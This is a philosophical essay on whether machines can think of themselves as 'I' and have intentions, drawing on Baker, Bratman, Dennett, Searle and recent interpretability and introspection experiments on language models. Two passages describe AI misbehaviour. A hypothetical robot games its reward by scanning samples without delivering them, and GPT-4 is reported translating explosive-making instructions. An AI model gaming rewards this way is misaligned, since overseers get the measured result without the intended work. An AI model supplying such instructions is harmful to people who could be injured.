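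Rapaport and his co-authors' program Cassie has to understand reports about other people's beliefs. If someone tells Cassie that Oscar knows that he himself is rich, Cassie should conclude that Oscar is rich. In the team's earlier representation of such reports, the rule that whatever people know is true would have led Cassie to conclude that it was itself rich. Rapaport and his colleagues solved this by using one node in the network both for Oscar and for the person Oscar believes to be rich, and by recording his name separately. Cassie's own "I" is a pointer to a node. Since a name attaches to a node only through a further belief, Cassie could in principle have beliefs about someone called "Cassie" without connecting them to the node its "I" points to. J. Johnson was in the same position, but SHRDLU could not have been, because its "I" was just another name for SHRDLU.

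None of this shows that Cassie thinks, and a robot may not need a symbol for "I". *Now*, a paper on the same problem in artificial intelligence, argues that designers should build this sort of relativity into the way reasoning and acting interact, not into the language the robot uses to represent its beliefs. Teller's robots work this way. But Baker's claim was about how we describe computers, and we may need "it itself" to describe a robot's beliefs even if the robot has no symbol for "I".

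### The computer that answers for its neighbour

One of Baker's arguments is about a mistake that she thought only a machine could make. If Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be wrong about what she has, since it could be a mild heart attack. But nobody could sensibly tell her that the heartburn is really Ralph's. Baker then imagines a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and another computer, R. Q distinguishes the two machines when its answers call for names, but always answers as if it were R when they call for "I". If Q has three files open and R has twelve, Q says "I have twelve files open". Baker concludes that a computer's "I" works like a name, which can refer to the wrong thing.

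Q shows that a machine can produce grammatical "I" sentences without a first-person perspective, but not that every machine would be like Q. Some toddlers say "you" when they mean themselves, and we take this as a sign that they haven't mastered the word, because they clearly know whom they mean. The case also fits badly with Baker's own remark that "I" on a computer's screen always refers to the computer that produced it. On that view, Q's "I" refers to Q, and what it says about its files is false. We could say that Q has confused itself with R only if Q meant R by "I", but that would credit Q with more understanding than Baker wants to allow.

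Engineers can also make the mistake less likely. *Reasoning with Grounded Self-Symbols for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brody, Barham and colleagues, 2016) proposes basing a robot's symbol for itself on an analogue of efference copy, the copy of a movement command that a brain uses to distinguish the effects of its own movements from other events. An "I" tied to the source of the commands would be harder to attach to the wrong robot.

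Part of the contrast with Smith still holds. If someone wired a robot's battery gauge to another robot's battery, the first robot would report "my battery is low" when the other's was. If a surgeon connected Smith's nerves to Ralph's stomach, Smith could be wrong that her stomach was inflamed. She still couldn't be wrong that she was the one in discomfort, and it isn't clear that a machine without feelings has anything comparable to be right about. So the argument has some force if a first-person perspective requires consciousness, but Baker had not assumed this in 1981.

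She also declined to say what observable behaviour would convince her. To avoid circularity, a test would have to describe that behaviour without using "he himself", and she thought J. Johnson's case showed that no such description could be enough. If a machine passed for human in conversation, we would learn only that people can make mistakes. But she accepted that, by the same reasoning, there is no sufficient test for other people either. She didn't claim that we could never be justified in crediting a machine with a first-person perspective. She said that people show this perspective in patterns of action, language and thought. The same patterns should count as some evidence of it in a machine, unless there is a reason to discount them.

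### Looking inside language models

There is such a reason with language models. Their training text includes many descriptions people have given of their own minds, so a model can produce a convincing description of its "thoughts" without any access to what is going on inside it.

Early experiments partly avoided this problem. According to Fenoglio's (2026) survey in *Asymmetric Communication*, models have some ability to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations. They can partly recognise their own earlier output, though this depends on the wording of the prompt. Models fine-tuned to have a particular tendency could describe it when asked. But a model might get such answers right without examining itself, if the training that changed its behaviour also changed what it says about itself.

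A more direct method is to insert a concept into a model and test whether the model detects it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this using activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. For each of 50 randomly chosen words, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word, then subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey used the difference to represent the concept, and added it to the activations while the model answered a prompt explaining that someone might have injected a thought and asking whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly.

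Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic has since replaced, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer of the network. In 100 trials without an injection, neither it nor the other publicly released Claude models ever claimed to detect a thought. The same injections didn't make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions, which suggests they hadn't simply made it more inclined to say yes. Some failures were odd. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting any thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

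*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the same ability in models whose weights anyone can download. A version of Google's Gemma 3 that had only learned to continue text claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials with no injection and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. The ability appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The paper also traces part of the mechanism, in which some features in layers soon after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no".

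This mechanism may let the model detect only that something is odd. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect an injection but cannot reliably identify it. The models tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple", and their wrong guesses come sooner than the right ones. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this is consistent with leading theories of human introspection.

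A model that passes these tests has a state that depends on its other states and shapes what it says about them. That is a kind of self-representation, but Baker could compare it to the refrigerator. A smoke alarm that monitors its own battery also reports on itself without needing an "I" thought. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the distinction Baker cared about. The experimenter put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation, as if the model had said it. At the next turn, the model typically called the word an accident. If the experimenter also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional.

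The transcript attributed "bread" to the assistant in both cases, so the model's answer depended on something other than the transcript. That looks a little like the difference between knowing what someone did, when that person is in fact you, and knowing that you did it yourself. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. The model is also easy to fool, since it took responsibility for a word it had never chosen. It was wrong about what it did, but this isn't quite Q's mistake, because the model doesn't take itself for another machine.

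Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this introspection. Fenoglio reports that some require a causal link between the state and the report, some require access to oneself that no outsider could match, and others require only a reliable model of oneself. Lindsey requires, among other things, that the model represent the state as its own before reporting it, and says the experiments give only indirect evidence of this. Fenoglio objects that none of these abilities makes a model answerable for its reports, since being answerable means taking part in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you. Being answerable may matter a great deal for promising, but in 1981 Baker required only that a machine have states it would express with "I".

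The experiments do not show whether models are conscious. When Lindsey injected concepts such as "shutdown", the model sometimes described emotional reactions, but the design could not establish whether it felt anything. Baker's later view requires consciousness for a first-person perspective, so the experiments cannot show that a model has one in that sense. Her earlier view does not require it, and her arguments from 1981 give us no good reason to think that machines *necessarily* lack a first-person perspective. It is much less clear whether any existing model has one. The best evidence is that models can sometimes detect an oddity in their own processing, but they failed to do so in most trials, and this ability may require much less than thinking of oneself as oneself.

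### What "I" refers to in a chatbot

Unit 7 has one body and one battery, so once it has a first-person belief, it is clear whom the belief is about. It is harder to say whom a language model's first-person belief would be about. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, consider a model that answers a single prompt with no memory or tools. The only record is a piece of text and a reply, and they find it unclear how to distinguish an agent from the model, the prompt or the surroundings that the text describes. Several agents may also run on the same model. Feeding earlier turns back into the model makes its replies more consistent, but the continuity then depends on whoever selects and edits the text.

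In a language model's output, the word "I" could refer to the model's weights, the numbers that are fixed by training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. This reading fits "I was trained on a large amount of text" but not "as I said earlier", which is about one conversation, because the same weights are used in a great many other conversations where nothing of the kind was said. "I try to be honest" seems most naturally to describe the character that the company trained the model to present, rather than the weights or a single conversation.

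In the injection experiments, an injection changes the activations in one run of the network but not the weights, so when "I detect an injected thought" is true, it is true of that run. The character the model is playing also matters. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that the ability was strongest when the model was answering as the assistant in its usual format. When the "user" was asked to detect the injection, or the roles were removed altogether, the ability was weaker but the model still produced no false alarms. When the model was cast as a character called Bob, or wrote a scene about an AI reporting on its own state, it made things up.

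It would be acceptable for "I" to refer to different things in different sentences, as when a driver says "I'm parked outside" about a car. A speaker also doesn't have to know which thing "I" refers to. Baker points out that one can use the word correctly without recognising oneself under any name or description, as J. Johnson did for months on the farm. But Johnson's "I" referred to a particular man in Vermont even though he didn't know who that was, whereas there may be no fact about which thing a chatbot's "I" refers to. This matters for "I shall", which ties the one who decides to the one who will act. Suppose a chatbot without any stored memory says, "I'll look into it tomorrow." The weights will still exist tomorrow, but they will hold no trace of the statement. The conversation may never resume. The character will appear in countless other conversations, but it won't know in any of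 them that there was something to look into.

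## Defining intention by the work it does

Baker asked whether a machine could think a particular kind of thought. Other philosophers, and many computer scientists who write about intention, start from what intentions do for the people who have them. On a functional account, a state is an intention because of what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. We classify pumps in a similar way, by what they do. A heart is muscle and a bicycle pump is metal, but both are pumps because they move a fluid. If intentions are like pumps, a machine has one when some state inside it plays the right causal role, and the ability to think "I" matters only if no state could play that role without it.

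### What an intention is for

*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) gives the best-known account of what intentions do. It starts from the observation that people plan ahead. They often decide today what they will do next week, which lets them coordinate their activities over time and with other people's. Intentions are typically parts of such plans.

Nina's intention to paint her kitchen on Saturday affects her thinking and actions in several ways. It gives her problems to solve, such as getting paint and brushes and finding somewhere to put the table. It also rules out conflicting options, which is why she turned down lunch. It makes her less likely to reconsider her plan. When a friend praises wallpaper on Thursday, Nina doesn't weigh paint against paper again, though she might if she found damp in the plaster. The intention also leads her to check her progress, so if the old yellow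 shows through the first coat, she puts on a second.

A desire does none of this by itself. Bratman might want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, while knowing that he can't do both, without being irrational. If he *intended* to do both, he would be irrational, because no plan containing both could succeed if his beliefs are true. His reason for requiring intentions to be consistent is practical: plans that can't be carried out together don't help anyone coordinate. The same reason would apply to a delivery robot that has to run six errands on one battery, whether or not it is conscious or has any idea of itself.

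Bratman uses two video games to show that intending to do something differs even from trying to do it. He plays both at once, one with each hand, steering a missile towards a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but each is hard to hit, so trying for both improves his chances of hitting one. Suppose that he hits target 1 by skill. He surely hit it intentionally. But if he intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, because he was trying for both in the same way. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he couldn't carry out together, which is irrational, yet his strategy was sensible. Bratman concludes that he hit the target intentionally without intending to hit it, though he did intend something, such as to try for each target.

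A guided missile that corrects its course towards a ship shows at most that a machine can aim at something. To show that the missile intends to hit the ship, we would also have to show that this aim constrains whatever else it plans.

An agent, like the man at Anscombe's pump, need not intend everything it expects to cause. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces Bratman's example of two wartime pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorise the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and knows that this will also kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber intends it. We can explain the difference by what intentions do. If the enemy evacuates the school, Terror Bomber needs a new plan, but Strategic Bomber can carry on and will presumably be relieved.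 We could test a machine the same way by preventing a result it expects and watching whether it looks for another way to produce it.

### Choice with commitment

In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned Bratman's account into a definition in formal logic. They meant it as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set the definition out in two steps. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

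P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ CHOOSE(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p))

INTEND(x, a) ≡ P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a))

The first line defines an agent x as having a persistent goal that p if it meets three conditions. First, it has chosen that p come true later, meaning that p comes true in all the futures it has picked from those it thinks possible. Second, it believes that p isn't true yet. Third, it won't stop choosing p until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. The symbol □ means "always", so □¬p means that p is false from now on.

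The second line defines an intention to do an action a as a persistent goal of having done a immediately after believing one was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If a robot intends to ring the bell at reception but backs into it while parking, it has rung the bell but hasn't carried out its intention.

*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) also allows an agent to hold an intention relative to its other goals and beliefs. *Eva* (Cohen and Galescu, 2023) writes this as an extra term q, which is usually the agent's reason for having the goal. An agent that no longer believes q may drop the goal.

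Suppose a hospital robot has to take a blood sample from a ward to the laboratory by noon because a doctor has ordered a test. It intends to deliver the sample by noon, relative to the doctor's wanting the test. It works out that corridor B is the quickest route, so it also intends to drive down corridor B by 11.40, relative to its intention to deliver the sample. At 11.35 it finds a bed blocking corridor B.

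The bed alone doesn't entitle the robot to drop an intention. If the robot believes that a porter will move the bed soon enough for it to get through by 11.40, it keeps its intention and waits. If it concludes that the bed will be there until the afternoon, it believes that it can't drive down corridor B by 11.40, and it may drop that intention. But it must keep the intention to deliver the sample, because the sample isn't in the laboratory yet, the robot doesn't believe that getting it there by noon is impossible, and the doctor still wants the test. The robot therefore has a new problem to solve, so it turns round, drives away from the laboratory to the lift, and goes through the basement. If a nurse it meets on the way asks it to fetch linen from the far wing, it refuses, because it couldn't do that and reach the laboratory in time.

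The robot may drop its intention to deliver the sample once it believes it has done so. It may also drop the intention if it finds that the lift is out of order and no other route will get it there by noon. If the doctor cancels the test, the robot may drop the intention even though the basement route is clear, along with any intentions that depended on it, such as the intention to take the lift.

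The computer scientists Cohen and Galescu have built a conversational system, Eva, that stores its beliefs, goals and intentions as logical formulas. In one of their examples, a user asks whether there are any vaccination centres nearby, and Eva infers that the user wants to be vaccinated. It plans to find out whether she is eligible, and asks her age. When she asks why, Eva looks up the goal behind its question, explains that it has to determine whether she is eligible, and asks her age again. If another computer system reports that an action has failed, Eva treats the action as impossible and drops its intention to perform it, but may look for another way to achieve the same goal.

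Cohen and Levesque's definition is probably too strict about changing one's mind. Suppose Nina wakes up on Saturday and decides she would rather read. We would normally say that she had intended to paint and then changed her mind. But she stopped choosing to paint without believing that the kitchen was finished or that she could never paint it. Without q, the definition implies that she never intended to paint it. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent with this kind of commitment fanatical. Adding q helps if q is something like the doctor's order, but if q is only that Nina still feels like painting, her intention is barely more settled than a desire.

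Under this definition, what an agent intends now also depends on what happens to it later. If a power surge wipes the robot's memory at 11.30, the robot stops choosing to deliver the sample without having acquired any of the beliefs that would permit this. The definition then implies that the robot didn't intend to deliver the sample even at 11.00, before anything had gone wrong.

Creel and colleagues discuss further problems that Munindar Singh raised, one of which is that under this definition an agent can't intend to do the same thing twice in a row. A robot that has just rung a bell believes it has done so, so it can't have the persistent goal of having just rung it. Creel and colleagues propose that an agent should intend an action together with its expected outcome. Someone who rings an alarm a second time wants to warn the people within earshot now, who may not be the same people as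 before.

Logicians may be able to repair these faults in the definition without giving up the functional approach. Bratman disagrees with Cohen and Levesque more deeply. He argues that intentions are distinctive states that we can't reduce to desires and beliefs, whereas the two define intention entirely in terms of what an agent believes and chooses over time. Baker could also object that the formulas refer to the agent, x, only by name, but Levesque's work with Lespérance gave robots a term, *self*, that could replace the name.

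### Dennett's intentional stance

Cohen and Galescu say that Eva behaves as though it has intentions, but they don't claim that it really has them. They refer to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks there may be little more to having intentions than behaving this way.

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use physics, as when we predict where a falling stone will land. We can assume that it will work as its designers meant it to, as when we set an alarm clock. Or we can take the intentional stance, in which we work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on them. His standard example is a chess computer, whose moves nobody can predict from its circuits, and whose program is too complicated for even its designers to use for prediction. But an opponent who assumes that the computer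 knows the rules and wants to win can often predict its next move, because it will probably make the best one. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way is a believer in the full sense.

Defining intention by its function lets some very simple things qualify. Jonathan Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* illustrates the basic pattern with a thermostat that "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will make it so, and closes the switch. Bennett puts "wants" and "thinks" in quotation marks, and the thermostat has nothing like an intention to heat the room on Saturday.

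Dennett and the functionalists agree that a machine's material doesn't matter, and neither requires it to think "I". They disagree about whether its internal workings matter. Imagine a second hospital robot that runs on an enormous table instead of stored goals and plans. The table lists every sequence of readings its sensors could produce in a day, with the right movement beside each. This robot would also turn back at the bed and go round through the basement. We can predict both robots equally well from the intentional stance, so on Dennett's view both should have the same aims. On a functional account, only the original robot intends to deliver the sample, because only it has a stored goal, and it would stop looking for routes if we deleted that goal.

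Dennett could fairly reply that such a table would need far too many entries for anyone to build, so in practice anything that behaves this flexibly will have suitable internal states. That is a good reason to treat flexible behaviour as evidence of intention, but it doesn't show that intention consists in that behaviour.

The two views also give different answers when a machine does very little. If the robot's motors fail while its goal and plan remain intact, it may still intend to deliver the sample, just as someone who wakes up paralysed may intend to get out of bed before she discovers that she can't. Someone using the intentional stance would wrongly predict that the robot will set off. Dennett can say that the stance assumes working motors, but we have to know something about the machine's insides to decide when to make that allowance.

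Investigators may sometimes have only a machine's behaviour as evidence. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes measures of agency and of an "intention quotient" for systems that make decisions under uncertainty. They are meant to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm, partly by generating counterfactual versions of what happened. Such a score could help an inquiry even if philosophers never agree on whether the machine intended anything.

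### Water running downhill

The philosopher John Searle thinks all such talk about machines is figurative. *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence* (Hauser, 1994) reports that Searle compares it to saying that water "tries to get to the bottom of the hill" by cleverly finding the easiest way down. We can treat water as if it had a mind, but it has none. Searle warns that if being able to treat something this way were enough for it to have a mind, everything would have one.

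He also has a different objection, to machines whose states do seem to be about something. Nina's shopping list is about paint only because she and other people read it that way. Without readers, it is a pattern of ink. The list has derived intentionality, while Nina's thought of paint has original intentionality. Searle thinks that a computer's states are like the list. According to *Robot Intentionality III*, course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he argues that even a computer's symbols aren't part of its physics, which includes only voltages. Observers interpret the voltages as symbols, and any aboutness the symbols have comes from those observers.

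The comparison with water works better against a loose reading of Dennett than against the functional account. Water blocked by a ridge collects behind it until it spills over. It never goes back uphill to reach a lower valley on the other side, whereas the hospital robot did something similar when it drove away from the laboratory to get to the lift. Water also has no plans that anything could conflict with, and it can't be persuaded that the bottom of the hill is no longer worth reaching. Even on Dennett's view, we gain nothing by crediting water with desires, since we can already use physics to predict where it will go.

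Hauser replies to Searle with an argument about action. Searle holds that raising an arm differs from an arm merely going up because the person's intention to raise it helps to cause the movement. He also holds that computers have no intentions. If both claims were true, there would be no difference between a robot raising its arm and the robot's arm going up. But there plainly is a difference. If a technician lifts the robot's arm to check its alignment, or a short circuit jerks it upwards, the robot has not raised its arm, just as a person has not raised an arm that a doctor lifts or a seizure jerks. Hauser concludes that Searle must be wrong either about what distinguishes actions from movements or about computers.

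Hauser thinks that a machine's action, like a person's, can be intended under one description and not under another. When he gives the print command, his computer initialises the printer. Because the printer stands to the east of the computer, this also sends current east. Hauser argues that the computer aims only to initialise the printer, because if he moved the printer to the west side, the computer would still initialise it but would send the current west. He takes the difference between what the computer aims to do and what it merely also does to depend on the program it is running, and so on the state of the computer itself, not on how an observer describes it. He contrasts talk of this aim with saying that the computer maliciously erased his files because it hates him, which everyone recognises as a figure of speech.

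Hauser is right that these distinctions are real, but they don't establish intentions. Searle could respond to the argument about the arm by giving up his analysis of action and still deny that robots intend anything. The printer example is also weaker than it seems, because a similar distinction applies to hearts, and nobody thinks that hearts have intentions. A heart's function is to pump blood, and its thumping noise is a by-product. If a surgeon moved the heart to the other side of the chest, it would still pump blood, but the noise would come from a different place. Hauser's computer is closer to the heart than to Nina, because it doesn't look for another way to get the page printed when the printer is off. The hospital robot does look for another way when it is blocked, so it supports Hauser's case better than his own example does.

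Hauser distinguishes three senses of acting. The first is mere causing, as when the wind uproots a tree. The second is purposeful action, which he thinks robots share with animals and children. The third is premeditated action that carries full legal and moral responsibility, and he supposes that computers can't act in this sense.

### Acting without a mind

Gunderson (1994), in *Movements, Actions, the Internal, & Hauser Robots*, accepts more of Hauser's argument than Searle would. He agrees that such machines literally act, under some descriptions but not others. But he thinks it is intuitively clear that they aren't conscious, and he denies that they have the mental states their actions seem to indicate. He concludes that detecting, calculating and similar activities don't require a mind. Hauser replies that what the machines do is some evidence that they have mental states, and that considerations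 about consciousness don't outweigh it.

Gunderson's position is coherent, and it fits how many people think about calculators. Most of us assumed that long division took thought until we saw machines do it. But the position is harder to defend for intention than for arithmetic. If an intention is whatever state does the jobs that Bratman described, then a machine with a state that does all of them has an intention. Gunderson would have to say that an intention requires something more, presumably consciousness. But Nina keeps her intention while she is asleep, so an intention doesn't have to be conscious at the time, though perhaps only a being capable of consciousness can have one.

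One can also resist the functional account without mentioning consciousness. Lumer, in *The Volitive and the Executive Function of Intentions*, argues that the view Bratman made popular treats intentions as executive states, which get plans carried out. Lumer thinks intentions have a second function, which is to represent what we want and prefer to happen and to bring together our motives for and against an action. The hospital robot clearly has states that serve the executive function. It is less clear that it has states that serve the second, because it was carrying out a doctor's order, not weighing the delivery against something else it cared about. A functionalist can accept Lumer's point and add this function to the account, in which case some machines may not have intentions. A robot that weighed several goals of its own against one another would have a stronger claim to having them.

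### Whether a machine's aims are borrowed

This raises Searle's worry about derived intentionality again. Even if the robot has a state that functions as an intention, someone may say that the aim really belongs to the engineers, and that the robot has it only in the way a list has a meaning.

The philosopher Fred Dretske offers a way to test this claim, because he explains what our states are about by how we acquired them. *Knowledge and the flow of information* (Dretske, 1983) describes a belief as a structure that has acquired a certain information-carrying role through learning. Suppose a robot's programmer has written the rule "if the red light is on, turn round", because a red light in this hospital means a locked door. The light controls the robot's movements because the programmer knew what the light meant. Now suppose another robot starts with no such rule and learns from thousands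 of practice runs, with a reward for each delivery. After a while, some state inside it that responds to the red light comes to make it turn round, because the light went with locked doors and turning round at locked doors led to more deliveries. Nobody assigned the state this role, and the engineers may not even know it exists.

Engineers chose the reward, but where an aim came from doesn't settle whose aim it is. Shepherds have bred sheepdogs for generations to round up sheep, and they train each dog to do it on command. The purpose was the shepherds', but the dog literally rounds up sheep. Children similarly get many of their aims from parents and teachers.

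A learned aim can also differ from the one its designers intended. Suppose the engineers reward the robot whenever it scans a sample at the laboratory door, assuming it will then hand the sample over. The robot may learn to scan the sample and drive off with it. If its aim were merely borrowed from the engineers, it would be to deliver samples. But the robot takes detours to reach the scanner, tries again when a scan fails, and makes no effort to hand anything over. The best explanation is that it aims to get samples scanned, which nobody wanted for its own sake.

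Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to show how a state could misrepresent anything, and a state that can't be wrong isn't a belief. If someone hangs a red lamp in an open doorway and the robot turns round, we want to say that it wrongly took the door to be locked. But its state may only ever have been about red lights, in which case it made no mistake. Red lights and locked doors always went together during training, so we can't tell from the history of rewards which it was. If Slater is right, Dretske hasn't explained how states acquire original intentionality. But Dretske meant his explanation to cover animals and people as well as robots, and animals and people also learn from things that happen to go together. The objection therefore gives us no reason to think that a robot's aims are borrowed while a dog's are its own.

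## Whether present AI systems have states that work like intentions

Language models, like the robot that learned to turn round at a red light, acquired their internal states through training, so it is fair to ask whether those states represent anything and, if they do, whether any of them settles what the model does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein find quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs, desires and intentions.

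Their case for representation rests on five conditions from different theories. An internal state should carry information about the world, help to produce the system's behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from some kind of selection. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board. A separate program could work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares held a black piece, a white piece or no piece, with an error rate of 1.7%. The researchers also left out of the training data every game that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves, and the model played those games equally well.

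Sceptics often object that such models learn only to predict the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that keeping track of the board is a good way to predict the next move, so training can favour it. The missing games also partly answer Slater's worry about Dretske, because a state that was only about familiar sequences of moves should have failed on unfamiliar ones. But representing a board is different from being settled on a move, and nothing in these results suggests that Othello-GPT has a plan to take a corner.

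### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found something closer to an intention when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "a starving rabbit". States that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word, with the rhyme having little influence until the end of the line.

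The researchers then altered these states. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. To do so, it usually had to write a different line. For example, the second line of one poem originally ended in "the peaceful night", but with "green" inserted it became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

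The state therefore has two of the functions that Bratman attributed to intentions. It concerns something the model hasn't done yet, and it leads the model to find suitable means, since even "like", in the middle of the line, depended on "rabbit" coming at the end. It is less clear that the model had settled on "rabbit", because both candidates were active at the line break, as one would expect of someone still choosing. The researchers found such states in only about half of the poems they examined, though they may have missed some.

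A harder test would leave the model's chosen word unchanged but put an obstacle before it, as the bed blocked the hospital robot. An experimenter could force an awkward third word into the line and see whether the model still reached "rabbit". Even if it did, the intention would last only one line.

### Names for new things

Another argument for intentions in language models starts from the names they invent. The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards these models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend a version of this view. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to him because an author used his name, and the photocopier doesn't need a mind. They argue that even a sentence nobody has written before can inherit its meaning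 in this way. A simple program that swaps names at random might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because its words and grammar come from people.

New names for new things are harder to explain. Imagine that a model helps someone design a board game and calls one of its new pieces "the Orrin". Nobody in the training data used that name for that piece, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier users. If the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, it can intend to call the piece "the Orrin" just as a person can, and that intention would explain why the name refers to the piece. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models show evidence of such states if interpretationism, the view behind Dennett's intentional stance, is true.

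A defender of the library view could reply that the user supplies the reference by taking "the Orrin" to be the name of the piece. This reply works for a conversation, but less well for a language agent that names a file early in a task and uses the name correctly forty steps later with nobody reading. The argument still depends on interpretationism, though, and an intention to use a word for something is very different from an intention to deceive or to keep a promise.

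### Outcomes a system would stop pursuing

Interpretationists also have to say *which* intentions best explain what a system does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided the outcome were certain to follow from that action too. Alice waters her plants, but she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow without water, so by this test she intends to make them grow.

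Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So Bob intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, just as Strategic Bomber doesn't intend to kill the children.

Sometimes no single reason is enough for an agent to act. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to save tax, and she would keep her money if she could get only one of these benefits. The definition therefore uses a set of outcomes that would change the agent's choice if all of them were guaranteed anyway, but not if only some of them were. The agent intends every outcome in that set, which for Alice doesn't include the newsletter she receives for donating.

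Since it is hard to inspect an AI system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also give a version that refers only to behaviour. Leaving out a refinement for random events, it says that a system intends outcome O if O belongs to a set of outcomes Y such that

Γ(M_Y) ≠ Γ(M)

and no smaller part of Y would make this true. M is the system's situation, M_Y is the same situation with Y guaranteed, and Γ gives what the system does in each. They prove that the two versions agree if the system acts optimally however its situation changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

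The test gives a sensible result for CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

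Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They told it to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user's question already mentioned a banana, but kept steering the user towards bananas if the question mentioned an apple. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

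In another conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to attempt self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. The banana experiment is more convincing, because the apple control shows that merely mentioning a fruit was not enough to stop the hints. The ambulance experiment has no such control, so mentioning the ambulance may have changed the answer for some other reason.

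The test can also give badly wrong results. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive. Alternatively, the sentence may have changed how the model weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

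A thermostat passes the behavioural test too, since it doesn't turn on the heating in a room that is warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, but say it is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. They also leave out intentions for the future. At most, then, GPT-4 resembles Nina when she drags the table to get at the walls, not on Wednesday, when she has decided to paint but hasn't started.

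### Agents that keep their plans in a file

A language agent can have a state that lasts from Wednesday to Saturday, because its software stores the plan. In the agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, beliefs, desires and plans are sentences in a file. They think the best candidate for a desire is a sentence in that file that begins "You desire that". The program around the model gives the sentence the role of a desire by feeding it to the model when the agent plans. The agents also use their goals to decide which new observations deserve attention, and some philosophers think directing attention is part of what desires do. By the same reasoning, the best candidate for an intention is an entry in the agent's plan for the day.

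Searle would presumably compare such an entry to Nina's shopping list, which is about paint only because people read it that way. But here the model reads the entry, and the model is part of the agent. If someone changed "invite everyone to the party" to "cancel the party", the agent would probably try to cancel it, without a person having to interpret the file. Neither the model nor the file could do this alone, so if anything has the intention, it is the whole agent.

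The Smallville agents lived in a simulation, but coding agents now do similar things with real software. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how these agents break a task into parts, write a plan as a bulleted list, follow it, run tests and try again when something fails. They consider this striking new evidence, but they have three reservations. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training may have produced competing tendencies with no clear order among them.

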